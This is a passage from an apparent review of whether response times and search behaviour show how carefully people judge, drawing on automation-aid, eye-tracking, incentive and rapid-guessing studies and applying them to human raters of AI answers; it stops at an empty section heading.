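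Judging from a few well-chosen facts can work nearly as well as using all of them. In computer simulations of such choices, one rule was to pick the option that scored best on the most important attribute and ignore the rest. When some attributes mattered much more than others, this rule achieved about 90% of the improvement over random choice that came from weighing everything, with about 40% as many mental operations. A rater who stops early may be following a similar rule.

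The students were, sensibly, more likely to stop when the unopened boxes could do little to change the ranking of the rows. A fall of one standard deviation in the estimated benefit of looking further more than doubled the chance that a student would stop. But students were also more likely to stop because they had already opened many boxes, whatever the remaining ones were worth. They would have earned more by opening fewer boxes per game and playing more games.

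### Checking automated advice

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) logged operators' checks of automated advice against the raw data behind it in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, the operator had to identify it and order the right repair. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until the operator clicked on them, and each click showed one reading for ten seconds. Confirming a diagnosis took two to four readings, and for the most complex faults the operator also had to intervene in the system and watch the result.

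In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 worked without one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly.

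Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error had not opened significantly more of the essential readings than those who missed it, but they had spent longer on each one. On the earlier faults, where the aid was right, the two groups had spent about the same time per reading. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while the others kept to their usual pace.

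In this case, time per item provided information that the log of opened readings did not, but it is less clear how a developer could use it. The students may have slowed down because they had already noticed the contradiction, so making everyone look at each reading for longer would not necessarily have helped.

Total time was a poorer measure of how much information students looked at. Over three blocks of work, students opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, yet the time they took to verify a diagnosis did not change significantly. Students whose aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis took 20.9 seconds on average to start a correct repair, against about 28 seconds for students with simpler aids, but the three groups inspected similar shares of the essential readings overall. Part of the gap may be the time students with simpler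 aids spent picking a repair from a menu, which the fuller aid did for its users. On the most complex faults, however, the faster students skipped more of the checks.

A second experiment, with 88 other students, tested whether having seen the aid fail made people more careful. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

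Among the students who worked longest with the aid, those who had seen it fail inspected 97.4% of the essential readings, and the rest 92.0%. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) found no significant difference in how long the two groups took to check a diagnosis. With two to four essential readings per fault, the 5.4-point gap is about one extra reading every five to nine faults. At a few seconds per reading, this would lengthen the average check by less than a second, which other differences between people could easily hide. The missing checks still mattered, since six of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had not opened every reading they needed.

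The other five students had opened the readings. As soon as each student decided, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said that nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading they had opened was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble remembering the readings.

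Five people is a small number, and they answered the questions after accepting the diagnosis, so some may have reconstructed the readings from it. Either way, a complete log of what they opened would have misrepresented what they knew.

How often this happens seems to vary with the circumstances. Manzey and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked fully, and only a minority of the people who had checked everything made the mistake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, reports that experts and novices both tend to rely too much on automated advice, and that training and instructions do not prevent this. The second experiment suggests that experiencing a failure may work better than hearing a warning, since all the students had heard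 the warning.

### Radiologists and pathologists

Medical images have an advantage over most preference data because experts can establish the correct diagnosis and mark where its signs appear. Eye-tracking studies measure how soon a doctor looks at one of these places, how long the doctor looks at it, and how long the doctor views the whole image. According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, correct decisions generally go with a shorter total viewing time and an earlier first look at the relevant place.

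The doctors who took longer were more often wrong, which is the opposite of what we would expect if longer times reflected more care. Part of this pattern probably comes from differences between cases, as with the chess positions, because obvious abnormalities are both quick to find and easy to diagnose. Experts may also recognise an abnormality with less searching.

When pathologists examine tissue on a screen, they zoom and pan across a very large image, and the viewing software can log each part they display. In *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images*, 32 pathologists interpreted sets of 36 skin cases, producing 1,073 interpretations. The software recorded the position, magnification and time of every view. Each case had a reference diagnosis and a marked region that showed its key features.

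Exposure is harder to define here than on an information board. At low magnification the whole slide fits on the screen, but the details of single cells are too small to see. *Expertise in clinical pathology* therefore measured separately how much of the slide a person had covered at low, medium and high magnification. It also measured the share of time spent in areas containing crucial cues, counting a visit when the centre of the displayed part fell inside such an area. This would miscount a person looking at the corner of the screen, but it does separate time spent on relevant material from time spent elsewhere.

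A developer could build a similar measure for AI answers by having an expert mark the sentences that contain an error or a decisive point, then recording whether raters reached them. This is feasible for factual questions, but people may not agree on which sentences to mark when the choice is between two poems.

### People reading AI answers

De Langis and colleagues blurred all the text except what was under the cursor, in a task close to ordinary preference labelling. They recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs of answers each, with three people judging each pair. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words. Participants rested the cursor long enough to count as reading on 59% of the words in the prompts and 55% of those in the answers. These shares understate what they took in, since readers pass quickly over words such as "the" and "a". Participants skipped more words towards the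 end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose.

De Langis and colleagues do not report how time and word coverage correlated, but they compared both measures between pairs of raters who agreed on an item and pairs who disagreed. Raters who disagreed spent about 7% longer per word (338 milliseconds, against 315 for those who agreed). Word coverage did not differ significantly, at 57% for raters who disagreed and 58% for those who agreed.

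This fits the view that people answer slowly when they are nearly indifferent, because they are more likely to disagree when two answers are about equally good. But the difference is small, and the test treated the pairs of people as independent even though the same three people form all three pairs on an item. The researchers also excluded any pause of more than four seconds on a word as a likely distraction, so if a rater paused for five seconds to check a claim, the reading time would not include those seconds.

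Participants returned to some part of the text in 54% of trials. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among raters who disagreed. Both add to the total time, so a long response could include either.

Raters may do some of this looking after they have made up their minds. Participants re-read the answer they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% went back to their chosen answer last, and de Langis and colleagues suggest that they were confirming their choice before submitting it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people evaluating AI answers and also found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred answers (*OASST-ETC Dataset*). If people look longer at an answer because they already like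 it, the extra time reflects their preference, not how much they learned before forming it.

Reading with the cursor is unnatural, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text visible and estimated gaze from people's own webcams. Fifty-nine online workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked AI models at least three questions on each, and rated the answers. In about half of the tasks, they compared two answers side by side. The software recorded gaze and mouse positions about ten times a second. Webcams are much less precise than laboratory eye trackers, and de Langis and colleagues had avoided them because webcams cannot reliably follow the small eye movements of reading.

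On average, the workers gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long ones. Workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some read to a certain point and then turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. This last group remained even though the researchers had checked how much of the text each worker viewed and removed 24 of the original 83 after reviewing their written summaries.

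Chang and colleagues put sessions of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so these curves show the order in which people read but not whether longer sessions covered more text. The website also required workers to spend at least 90 seconds on a topic. Few workers could have typed and rated three questions much sooner, but for any who did, the recorded time includes some waiting.

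In the study, mouse position was only weakly related to gaze position for short answers, but strongly related for medium and long answers, because people had to move the mouse to the text to scroll. A developer without eye trackers can therefore learn something from scrolling about how far a rater got through a long answer, but can learn little from the mouse about whether the rater read a short one.

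Records of gaze and mouse movement also helped to predict which answer a worker would prefer. Models that used only the text of the question and answers were right about 55% of the time, and adding these records raised the figure to 64%. However, a preference that is easy to predict in this way could still be poorly informed, for example if the worker reads only the answer they like.

### Why models of choice may need to include search

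The drift-diffusion model doesn't describe how a person decides which fact to look at next, or how long the person takes to read it. Hellmann and Pachur (2026), in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, tested how well the model accounts for response times when people choose between gambles. They gathered 14 data sets with 1,388 participants and 199,157 choices, and combined the model with cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The combined model predicts that people answer faster when their preference is stronger.

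The data sets varied considerably in how strongly they showed this pattern. The model fitted rather poorly when people accepted or rejected a gamble, and when they chose between two simple lotteries. It fitted satisfactorily when people chose between two lotteries that each had more than one non-zero outcome. Even where the model explained response times badly, its estimates of people's preferences were close to those from a model that ignored response times, with agreement of between 0.73 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

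Hellmann and Pachur conclude that a full account of response times would have to combine the search for information with the decision. This is plausible, but the pattern of the model's failures does not establish it. If unmodelled reading time were the main problem, one might expect the model to do worst on the lotteries with the most numbers to read, but it did better on those. A more direct test would be to record which outcomes people inspect, using an information board or an eye tracker.

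Leaving search out of a response-time model could matter more for AI answers than for gambles, because there is much more to read. At the average reading speed, two answers totalling 600 words take about 150 seconds to read, and two totalling 100 words take about 25. Suppose a rater has an equally strong preference in both cases and decides immediately after reading. A model that counts the whole response time as time spent weighing the answers would estimate a much weaker preference in the 150-second case than in the 25-second one.

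## Experiments that change the time allowed or the reward for accuracy

Slow answers often come from harder items or slower people, so researchers cannot tell from the accuracy of those answers what effect the extra time had. They can measure that effect by randomly giving some people more time or a larger reward for being right.

Extra time can make raters more accurate even when their slow answers are less accurate than their fast ones. Suppose that half the pairs in a batch are easy and half are hard. Raters take 20 seconds over an easy pair and are right 95% of the time. They take 60 seconds over a hard pair and are right 65% of the time. The software then makes a random half of the raters spend another 30 seconds on every pair. Their accuracy rises to 97% on easy pairs and 73% on hard ones, or 85% overall, compared with 80% for the other raters.

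Comparing large, randomly assigned groups is fair because they will contain similar shares of experts and slow readers. But the comparison doesn't show what people did with the time. A limit may make them anxious or lead them to skim, and a larger reward may make them concentrate harder as well as longer. In a study of online search, Crescenzi, Kelly and Azzopardi randomly gave half of their 43 participants five minutes per topic and the rest no limit. The researchers also added five-second delays after queries and clicks in half of the searches. Such delays lengthen a search without giving the participant new information, and they use up reading time when there is a five-minute limit.

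Researchers randomly assign the time people are allowed, not the time they choose to take. Comparing faster and slower people within one group therefore gives only a correlation. Dropping everyone who missed a deadline causes the same problem, because slow readers will miss it more often.

### Time limits and forced delays

Search engine developers pay people to judge how relevant a document is to a search request. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reported that time limits improved these judgments, with the best quality at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Further details of the experiments in Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, complicate that conclusion.

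In one experiment, online workers in the United States and India made 3,200 judgments with no time limit, on eight news documents for each of five topics. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, to compare the workers' majority votes with labels that information studies students had assigned earlier on a four-level scale. Kappa was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers. When the same documents disappeared after 15 seconds, it was 0.49 for the Americans and 0.50 for the Indians. The time limit did not harm agreement with these labels, but it did not clearly improve it.

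The gain was larger when each document stayed on the screen for a fixed time and workers could not move on early. With a 30-second display, kappa was 0.61 for the American workers and 0.50 for the Indian ones. But this display forced most people to wait, since with no time limit half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less and nearly 80% took less than 30. The improvement may therefore have come from making hasty workers keep the document open longer.

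The evidence for an ideal display time is weak. The comparison with unlimited time is between separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups in the same experiment, and the results vary irregularly with display time. Among the American workers, kappa was 0.61 at 30 seconds but 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds. The researchers also held the total viewing time per document at 150 seconds, so each majority vote combined 25 judgments at six seconds but only three at 50 seconds.

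Very short displays still produced useful judgments. American workers who saw a document for three seconds reached a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.52 at 15 seconds. At the average reading speed, a person can read about 12 words in three seconds, so a few words can evidently provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether a news story concerns a given topic. Workers could still answer after the document disappeared, so the limit restricted only how long they saw it. However, the three-second documents always came last, so practice may have raised the three-second kappa.

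*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of an AI model's answers to critical-thinking questions and asked participants to judge whether the answers were correct. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the experiment could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. The researchers suggest that future studies limit participants' time or record how long they look at each answer.

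Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the time allowed. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to study seven documents and write an essay defending their decision. In a pilot study without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Some participants in the main study could also use an AI chatbot with access to the documents.

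Afterwards, participants judged eight statements about the documents as right or wrong. Among those without a chatbot, the average score was 50.0% after 10 minutes and 57.9% after 30, so the longer time went with about 0.6 more correct judgments out of eight. "I don't know" counted as incorrect, so part of this gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. The two versions may also have attracted different people, because Zhi and colleagues describe random assignment only for access to the chatbot, and they paid $4 for the short version and $8 for the long one.

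### Larger rewards for right answers

A reward for accuracy leaves people free to decide how much longer to think. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered very large rewards to see whether common reasoning errors would disappear. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, who first answered two questions for a flat fee and then two of another kind for a possible bonus. They randomly assigned each session a bonus of 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

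In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. The student must work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The answer is 7.8%, but people tend to give much higher figures because they neglect how rare the disease is. Students saw such problems either as percentages or as counts of women with a diagram.

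In another task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about either numbers and colours or the legal drinking age. A third task, the reflection test, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5.

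| Task | Mean time, small bonus | Extra time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 157 s | +56 s | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates as percentages | 303 s | +142 s | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates as counts | 369 s | +191 s | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Card task, numbers and colours | 175 s | +52 s | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Card task, drinking age | 106 s | +29 s | 59% | +2.8 points |

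Across all tasks, the larger bonus increased response times by 39%, or 72 seconds on average. The share of right answers in the five tasks above rose by 3.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only the reflection test showed a significant improvement on its own. In one further task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. They took 24% longer for the larger bonus, but the number influenced them about as much as it did with the smaller bonus. Judging the bonus by response times alone would therefore overstate how well it worked.

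The data rule out large gains on the more abstract problems. At 95% confidence, any improvement was at most 4 points when base rates were given as percentages and 3 points on the card task with numbers and colours. The improvement could have been as large as 18 points when base rates were given as counts and 14 points on the drinking-age task.

Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems depend more on finding the right approach than on effort. On the reflection test, more time helps a student who is willing to check the tempting answer with simple addition, since if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120. In the cancer problem, a student who doesn't know how to combine the three percentages can reread them for another two minutes without getting closer to the answer.

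Students also had little sense that they were going wrong. On a scale from 0 to 7, their confidence averaged 5.3 for the base-rate problems and 6.2 for both the card task and the reflection test, and the larger bonus barely changed these averages. An expert panel of 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students overestimated the effect of money, predicting that performance would rise by about a quarter when the bonus increased a hundredfold.

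Within each bonus group, an extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Because students chose how long to take, this is only a correlation and could understate the benefit of time if the students who found a problem hardest also spent longest on it. Randomly varying the bonus avoids this problem, and the results also suggest a small benefit. Students with a strong incentive to think longer did so but improved little.

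### Instructions to deliberate or justify an answer

Asking people to think carefully costs less than paying them more. People given such instructions can decide much more slowly and feel that they are deliberating, yet still combine the evidence in the same way. If raters respond this way, their response times will rise without any gain in information.

The effect of asking people to justify an answer is hard to isolate because researchers often give them extra time as well. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Some had to answer quickly, while others had to wait before answering and also write a short paragraph explaining their answers. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the wait, the writing or the time pressure on the other group.

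The researchers repeated the test on language models. They expected the models to favour a rule's purpose when the instructions mentioned time pressure, and its wording when the instructions mentioned a delay. Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park to keep walkers safe, and an ambulance drives in to reach an injured walker. The ambulance breaks the rule as worded but arguably serves its purpose. If people who wait follow the wording more often, this does not show that they are better informed, because those who answer quickly have read the same sign. The people who wait may give more weight to a different consideration.

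In another study in Maddalena's thesis, workers had to spend at least 20 seconds on each document and give a written reason for every relevance score. The study collected more than 50,000 judgments from 1,481 workers, but every worker faced both requirements, so the results cannot show the effect of each. An experiment could separate the effects by randomly assigning workers to a minimum time, a required reason, both or neither.

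Writing a reason also takes time. If a rater's response time rises from 60 to 90 seconds and typing accounts for 25 of the extra 30, at most 5 seconds went to further reading or thought. But experienced crowd workers can explain their relevance judgments with almost no increase in total time. A written reason at least lets the developer check whether, for example, an error the rater cites is really in the answer.

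### The dispute over fast generosity

In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak argued that people are intuitively generous and become more selfish when they deliberate. Krajbich and colleagues describe part of the evidence, which came from response times in an anonymous game. Each player in a group of four received 40 units of money and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so contributing a unit cost the player half a unit and gave the other three players half a unit each. Players who decided faster contributed more, and Rand and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that generosity is intuitive.

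Krajbich and colleagues replied that people choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option, whatever process produced the preference. Generous choices should therefore be faster than selfish ones when contributing is attractive and slower when it is not. If fast choices instead reflect an intuitive impulse to give, fast players should give more regardless of the payoffs.

To test these predictions, the researchers changed how much each contributed unit returned to every player. At a return of 0.3, contributing a unit cost the player 0.7 units and gave the others 0.9 in total. At a return of 0.9, it cost 0.1 and gave the others 2.7. Each of the 175 students made one decision at each of three returns, in an order that varied between students.

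| Return to each player per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of students | Slower half of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (as in the 2012 study) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster students contributed less than half as much as the slower ones at the lowest return, but more than the slower ones at the highest. The gap at the original return was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the 2012 result. Krajbich and colleagues point out that players in the 2012 study contributed slightly more than half of their money on average, while their own students contributed slightly less than half. Their explanation predicts faster contributions in the 2012 study and slower ones in their own.

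A researcher can even create such a pattern by selecting questions after people have answered them. In another data set, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 now and an equal or larger sum later. They chose the immediate money 53% of the time, and these choices were 60 milliseconds faster than choices to wait, which was not a significant difference. Krajbich and colleagues then removed 76 choices per person in which the later sum was likely to be more attractive. In the remaining data, people chose the immediate money 68% of the time, and these choices were significantly faster, by 105 milliseconds, which made impatience seem intuitive.

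These results discredit the inference from response times, but they leave open whether people are intuitively generous. Rand and colleagues also ran experiments that put players under time pressure, and Krajbich and colleagues did not try to refute those. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers decide who has to answer quickly. But a hurried person may give more for reasons other than a generous impulse, such as misjudging the amounts.

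In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024), 300 participants repeatedly chose between a payment for themselves and a payment for another person. One group saw the payments as plain amounts, and the other had to add two numbers to work out each amount. The group that had to add gave the money away more often and responded less to changes in the amounts. Participants then saw the same numbers again and only had to say which was larger. The adding group showed a similar shift in this task, which did not involve generosity. Witzig concludes that the way people perceive numbers probably explains much of the effect on giving, and that time pressure may also affect choices in ways other than changing preferences.

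*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) criticises a more basic assumption in this debate, that some responses come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. If either can lead to a generous choice, even a perfect measure of which one a person used would not explain why people give.

The same mistake is easy to make with preference labels. Suppose a developer compares an old AI model with a much better new one. Raters will choose most of the new model's answers quickly and tend to hesitate when they choose the old model's. These speeds would reverse in a batch of questions that the old model handles better, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that people like the new model instinctively and the old one on reflection.

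### When extra time yields information

The cancer problem fits on one screen, so a student who has read it can gain from more time only by reasoning better. In the city council task, participants could also use extra time to read more documents. Those with 30 minutes opened more documents than those with 10, especially while writing, and remembered more. Zhi and colleagues gave one point for each document that a participant could summarise correctly from memory and half a point for a partly correct summary. Participants without a chatbot scored an average of 2.11 out of seven with 10 minutes and 2.99 with 30.

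Participants who had the chatbot throughout gained much less from the longer version. Their memory score was 1.85 after 10 minutes and 2.03 after 30. Their essay score, which rewarded valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about sources, was 3.49 after 10 minutes and 4.71 after 30, compared with 2.75 and 5.76 for participants without a chatbot. Having longer to write may explain some of each increase, but both groups had the same extra 20 minutes.

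One possible reason for the difference is that participants with the chatbot consulted fewer documents. In the logs from the 30-minute version, they opened an average of 2.42 documents while writing, compared with 3.63 for those without it, although they had time to consult material they had not read or only half remembered. Because Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned access to the chatbot within each version, this comparison is stronger than the one between 10 and 30 minutes. Participants with constant access to the chatbot still learned some of the material. On the right-or-wrong statements, those given 30 minutes scored nine points higher than those given 10, about the same difference as between the groups without a chatbot.

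Extra time is most likely to inform a rater who still has material to read and knows how to use it. For example, a rater who stops halfway through two medical answers might read for another minute and notice a dangerous dose in the last paragraph, but only if they know the correct dose or can look it up.

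## Response times on tests and in surveys

Test takers, like raters, answer many short items in a row. Because examiners know the right answers, researchers can check whether fast answers are worse than slower ones. Much of the evidence comes from low-stakes tests, whose results have no consequences for the test taker. A student who gains nothing from a good score has a reason to hurry, as does a rater paid a fixed amount per label.

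### Rapid guesses and response-time effort

A rapid guess is an answer that comes too fast for the person to have read the question and worked on it. In *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026) write that reported rates on large-scale tests range from under 1% of answers to nearly 20%. They describe an analysis of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls, whatever their ability. Accounting for rapid guessing moved the gender gap in the boys' favour by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science.

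People may guess rapidly because they are running out of time on a high-stakes test or because they don't care about a low-stakes one. In *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) mention that a person may also guess after glancing at an item and seeing that they can't answer it. This person has gathered a little information and used it to decide that more work would be pointless, as Gonçalves's model predicts for almost hopeless problems.

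Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, turned rapid guessing into a score for each test taker. Their method sets a time threshold for every item, gives a response 1 if it takes at least that long and 0 if it is faster, and averages these scores:

response-time effort = responses that reach their threshold / number of items

Suppose the threshold is 10% of the mean time that people spend on an item, but never more than 10 seconds. One student's ten answers might look like this:

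| Item | Mean time | Threshold | Student's time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 4 s | 38 s | 1 |
| 2 | 30 s | 3 s | 27 s | 1 |
| 3 | 60 s | 6 s | 51 s | 1 |
| 4 | 25 s | 2.5 s | 4 s | 1 |
| 5 | 50 s | 5 s | 44 s | 1 |
| 6 | 80 s | 8 s | 62 s | 1 |
| 7 | 35 s | 3.5 s | 2 s | 0 |
| 8 | 45 s | 4.5 s | 4 s | 0 |
| 9 | 120 s | 10 s | 9 s | 0 |
| 10 | 70 s | 7 s | 8 s | 1 |

Seven of the ten responses reach their threshold, so the student's response-time effort is 0.7. Welling and colleagues count a test taker as engaged only if this score is above 0.9, because estimates of ability become considerably distorted when more than a tenth of the responses are rapid guesses. A student who makes one rapid guess on a ten-item test scores 0.9 and therefore doesn't count as engaged.

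Despite its name, response-time effort does not measure how hard a person thought. The student's 8-second response to item 10, which took others 70 seconds, counts as much as the 62-second response to item 6. A student who read half of every question and then guessed could score a perfect 1.0.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest threshold is one fixed time for all items. Under a three-second threshold, the student above would have made one rapid guess instead of three. Rios and Deng (2021), in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, point out that a fixed threshold treats an item with a long text the same as a simple sum. A fixed threshold is easy to apply to thousands of items, but it tends to miss guesses.

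A threshold set as a percentage of the mean response time adapts to the item. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, the 10% rule gave thresholds between 1.8 and 5.2 seconds for 5,109 people. The ten-second limit in the example above comes from a rule by Wise and Gao, described in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*. However, the percentage is arbitrary, and rapid guesses lower the mean. If everybody works on an item for 60 seconds, the threshold is 6 seconds. If a third of them guess after 2 seconds instead, the mean falls to about 41 seconds and the threshold to 4.1, so the rule becomes more lenient as guessing becomes more common.

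Researchers use mixture models to look for two groups in the response times. When many people guess, a chart of the times for an item may show one hump for people who guessed and a later one for people who worked on the question. Researchers fit a curve to each group and set the threshold at the lowest point between the humps. This method has a clearer rationale than a fixed percentage, but it fails if the humps overlap too much to leave a dip. Rios and Deng also note criticism that it can produce thresholds above 30 seconds, which may flag people who were working as guessers.

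A fourth method uses the answers as well as the times to find the response time beyond which the share of right answers stays above what random guessing would achieve. It can fail on very hard items, where accuracy may never rise above chance, and on very easy ones, where accuracy may never fall to chance. Developers can't use it for ordinary preference labels, which have no answer key.

Rios and Deng pooled studies that had applied at least two methods to the same test data, with up to 86 comparisons per question. The methods differed noticeably in how many responses they flagged, especially when one used no data and another used both times and accuracy. But they produced similar average scores and similar estimates of item difficulty. A developer who wants to know which of two AI models people prefer on average might also find that the exact threshold matters little. The threshold matters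 more when the developer is deciding whether a particular rater was careless. Rios and Deng advise against using thresholds set without data to judge individuals.

Researchers can't directly observe which responses are guesses, so Holopainen and colleagues simulated data in which the guesses were known. They compared five methods across 4,680 combinations of conditions, such as sample size and item difficulty, and a mixture method came closest overall to the best possible response-time thresholds. In one set of conditions, 10% of responses were guesses, which typically took 0.67 seconds, while real attempts typically took 1.8 seconds. The best possible threshold missed about 56% of these guesses and wrongly flagged about one real attempt in 200. When guesses typically took only 0.09 seconds, the best possible threshold missed about 13% of them.

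These times are much shorter than on most tests because the researchers based them on a fast vocabulary test. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* examined real responses to such a test, using people's speed on a simple reaction task as an independent guide to which answers were guesses. Nine threshold methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of responses by Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% of those by other test takers, so a method that works for fluent speakers may make more mistakes with people who are less familiar with the language. The reaction task is an imperfect guide because it probably identifies thoughtless clicking but not guesses by people who first glanced at the question.

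### Whether fast answers are guesses

People who answer without reading should be right about as often as someone choosing at random, which is 25% of the time on items with four options. Wise and Kong found roughly this pattern in very fast answers, and this is the main evidence that such answers contain little information about what a person knows.

The match is less exact for individual items because people don't guess evenly. Holopainen and colleagues describe a study of 15 four-option items in which rapid guessers favoured the two middle options. They were right 33% of the time when the answer was B, but 14% of the time when it was D. A rater who labels without reading may also favour the answer on the left. If the software puts the two answers in random order, this habit adds noise to the labels without biasing them toward either AI model.

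Researchers also often use chance-level accuracy to choose the threshold. Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019) list it in *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* among the checks a threshold should pass. But if a researcher picks a threshold because answers below it are right 25% of the time, that accuracy is no longer independent evidence that the answers were guesses.

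On some tests, fast answers are often right. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks* looked for response-time thresholds that would mark rapid guessing on 11 items, and found that even very fast answers had decent accuracy on most of them. Two items had possible thresholds, at 6 and 8 seconds, but only one test taker answered faster than the first and eight faster than the second. The study found no clear rapid guessing.

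Sideridis and Alahmadi (2022), in *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding*, note that a fast response can reflect either excellent knowledge or a lack of effort. A hurried but knowledgeable person may also rule out some of the wrong options and guess among the rest. In their simulated data, one person answered five of seven items correctly and received an ability estimate of 1.02, on a scale where an item of average difficulty is at zero. If the scoring program wrongly treats this person as a rapid guesser, the estimate falls to −1.10, which corresponds to a 25% chance of answering an average item correctly.

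Flagging individual responses avoids some of this damage, since people often guess on some items and work on others. Lindner and colleagues gave 36 science items to 401 German pupils in the fifth and sixth grades. About 64% never guessed rapidly, and most of those who did began late in the test. Discarding all of a late guesser's answers would therefore waste the earlier, more careful ones. Guessing also began earlier among pupils with lower working-memory capacity and among those at non-academic schools, so removing the guessers would have changed the makeup of the sample.

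The simulation by Welling and colleagues supports correcting for guessing at the level of individual responses. They compared groups whose members differed in ability and in how often they guessed. Treating the flagged responses as missing corrected the comparison better than only adjusting for each person's overall response-time effort. This method assumes that guesses are unrelated to what the person would otherwise have answered, which is not the case when people guess mainly on the items they find hard.

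### Why a long time proves less than a short one

Items in the German science test averaged about 75 words, and Lindner and colleagues set the thresholds at 15% of the mean response time, or 5.6 seconds on average. At Brysbaert's average reading rate for adults, an adult would need 19 seconds to read 75 words and could read only 22 words in 5.6 seconds. A ten-year-old who answers after 10 seconds has probably not read the whole item but still passes the threshold.

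Researchers set thresholds this low to avoid flagging people who were working. As with raters, response time can rule out a full reading when it is very short, but it cannot confirm one. Lindner and colleagues warn that responses above the threshold do not necessarily reflect effort.

The assumptions in the simulation by Holopainen and colleagues imply that a very fast answer is much stronger evidence of guessing than any response time is of real work. In the conditions with slower guesses, an answer after 0.2 seconds is about 3,900 times as probable if the person is guessing as if they are working on the item. No response time is more than four times as probable if the person is working as if they are guessing. If 10% of all answers are guesses, an answer after 0.2 seconds has a 99.8% chance of being a guess. An answer after about 2 seconds, the time that most strongly indicates work, raises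 the chance that the person was working only from 90% to 97%.

By 6 seconds, that chance has fallen back to 82%, because the simulated guesses vary much more in length than the real attempts. This result depends heavily on how much the guesses are assumed to vary. Holopainen and colleagues acknowledge that a quarter of the simulated guesses took longer than a typical real attempt, and that people who respond so slowly may be partly engaged instead of guessing. With less variable guesses, a time of 2 seconds would be stronger evidence that the person had worked on the question, but it still would not show whether they had understood it.

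### Separating slow people from slow answers

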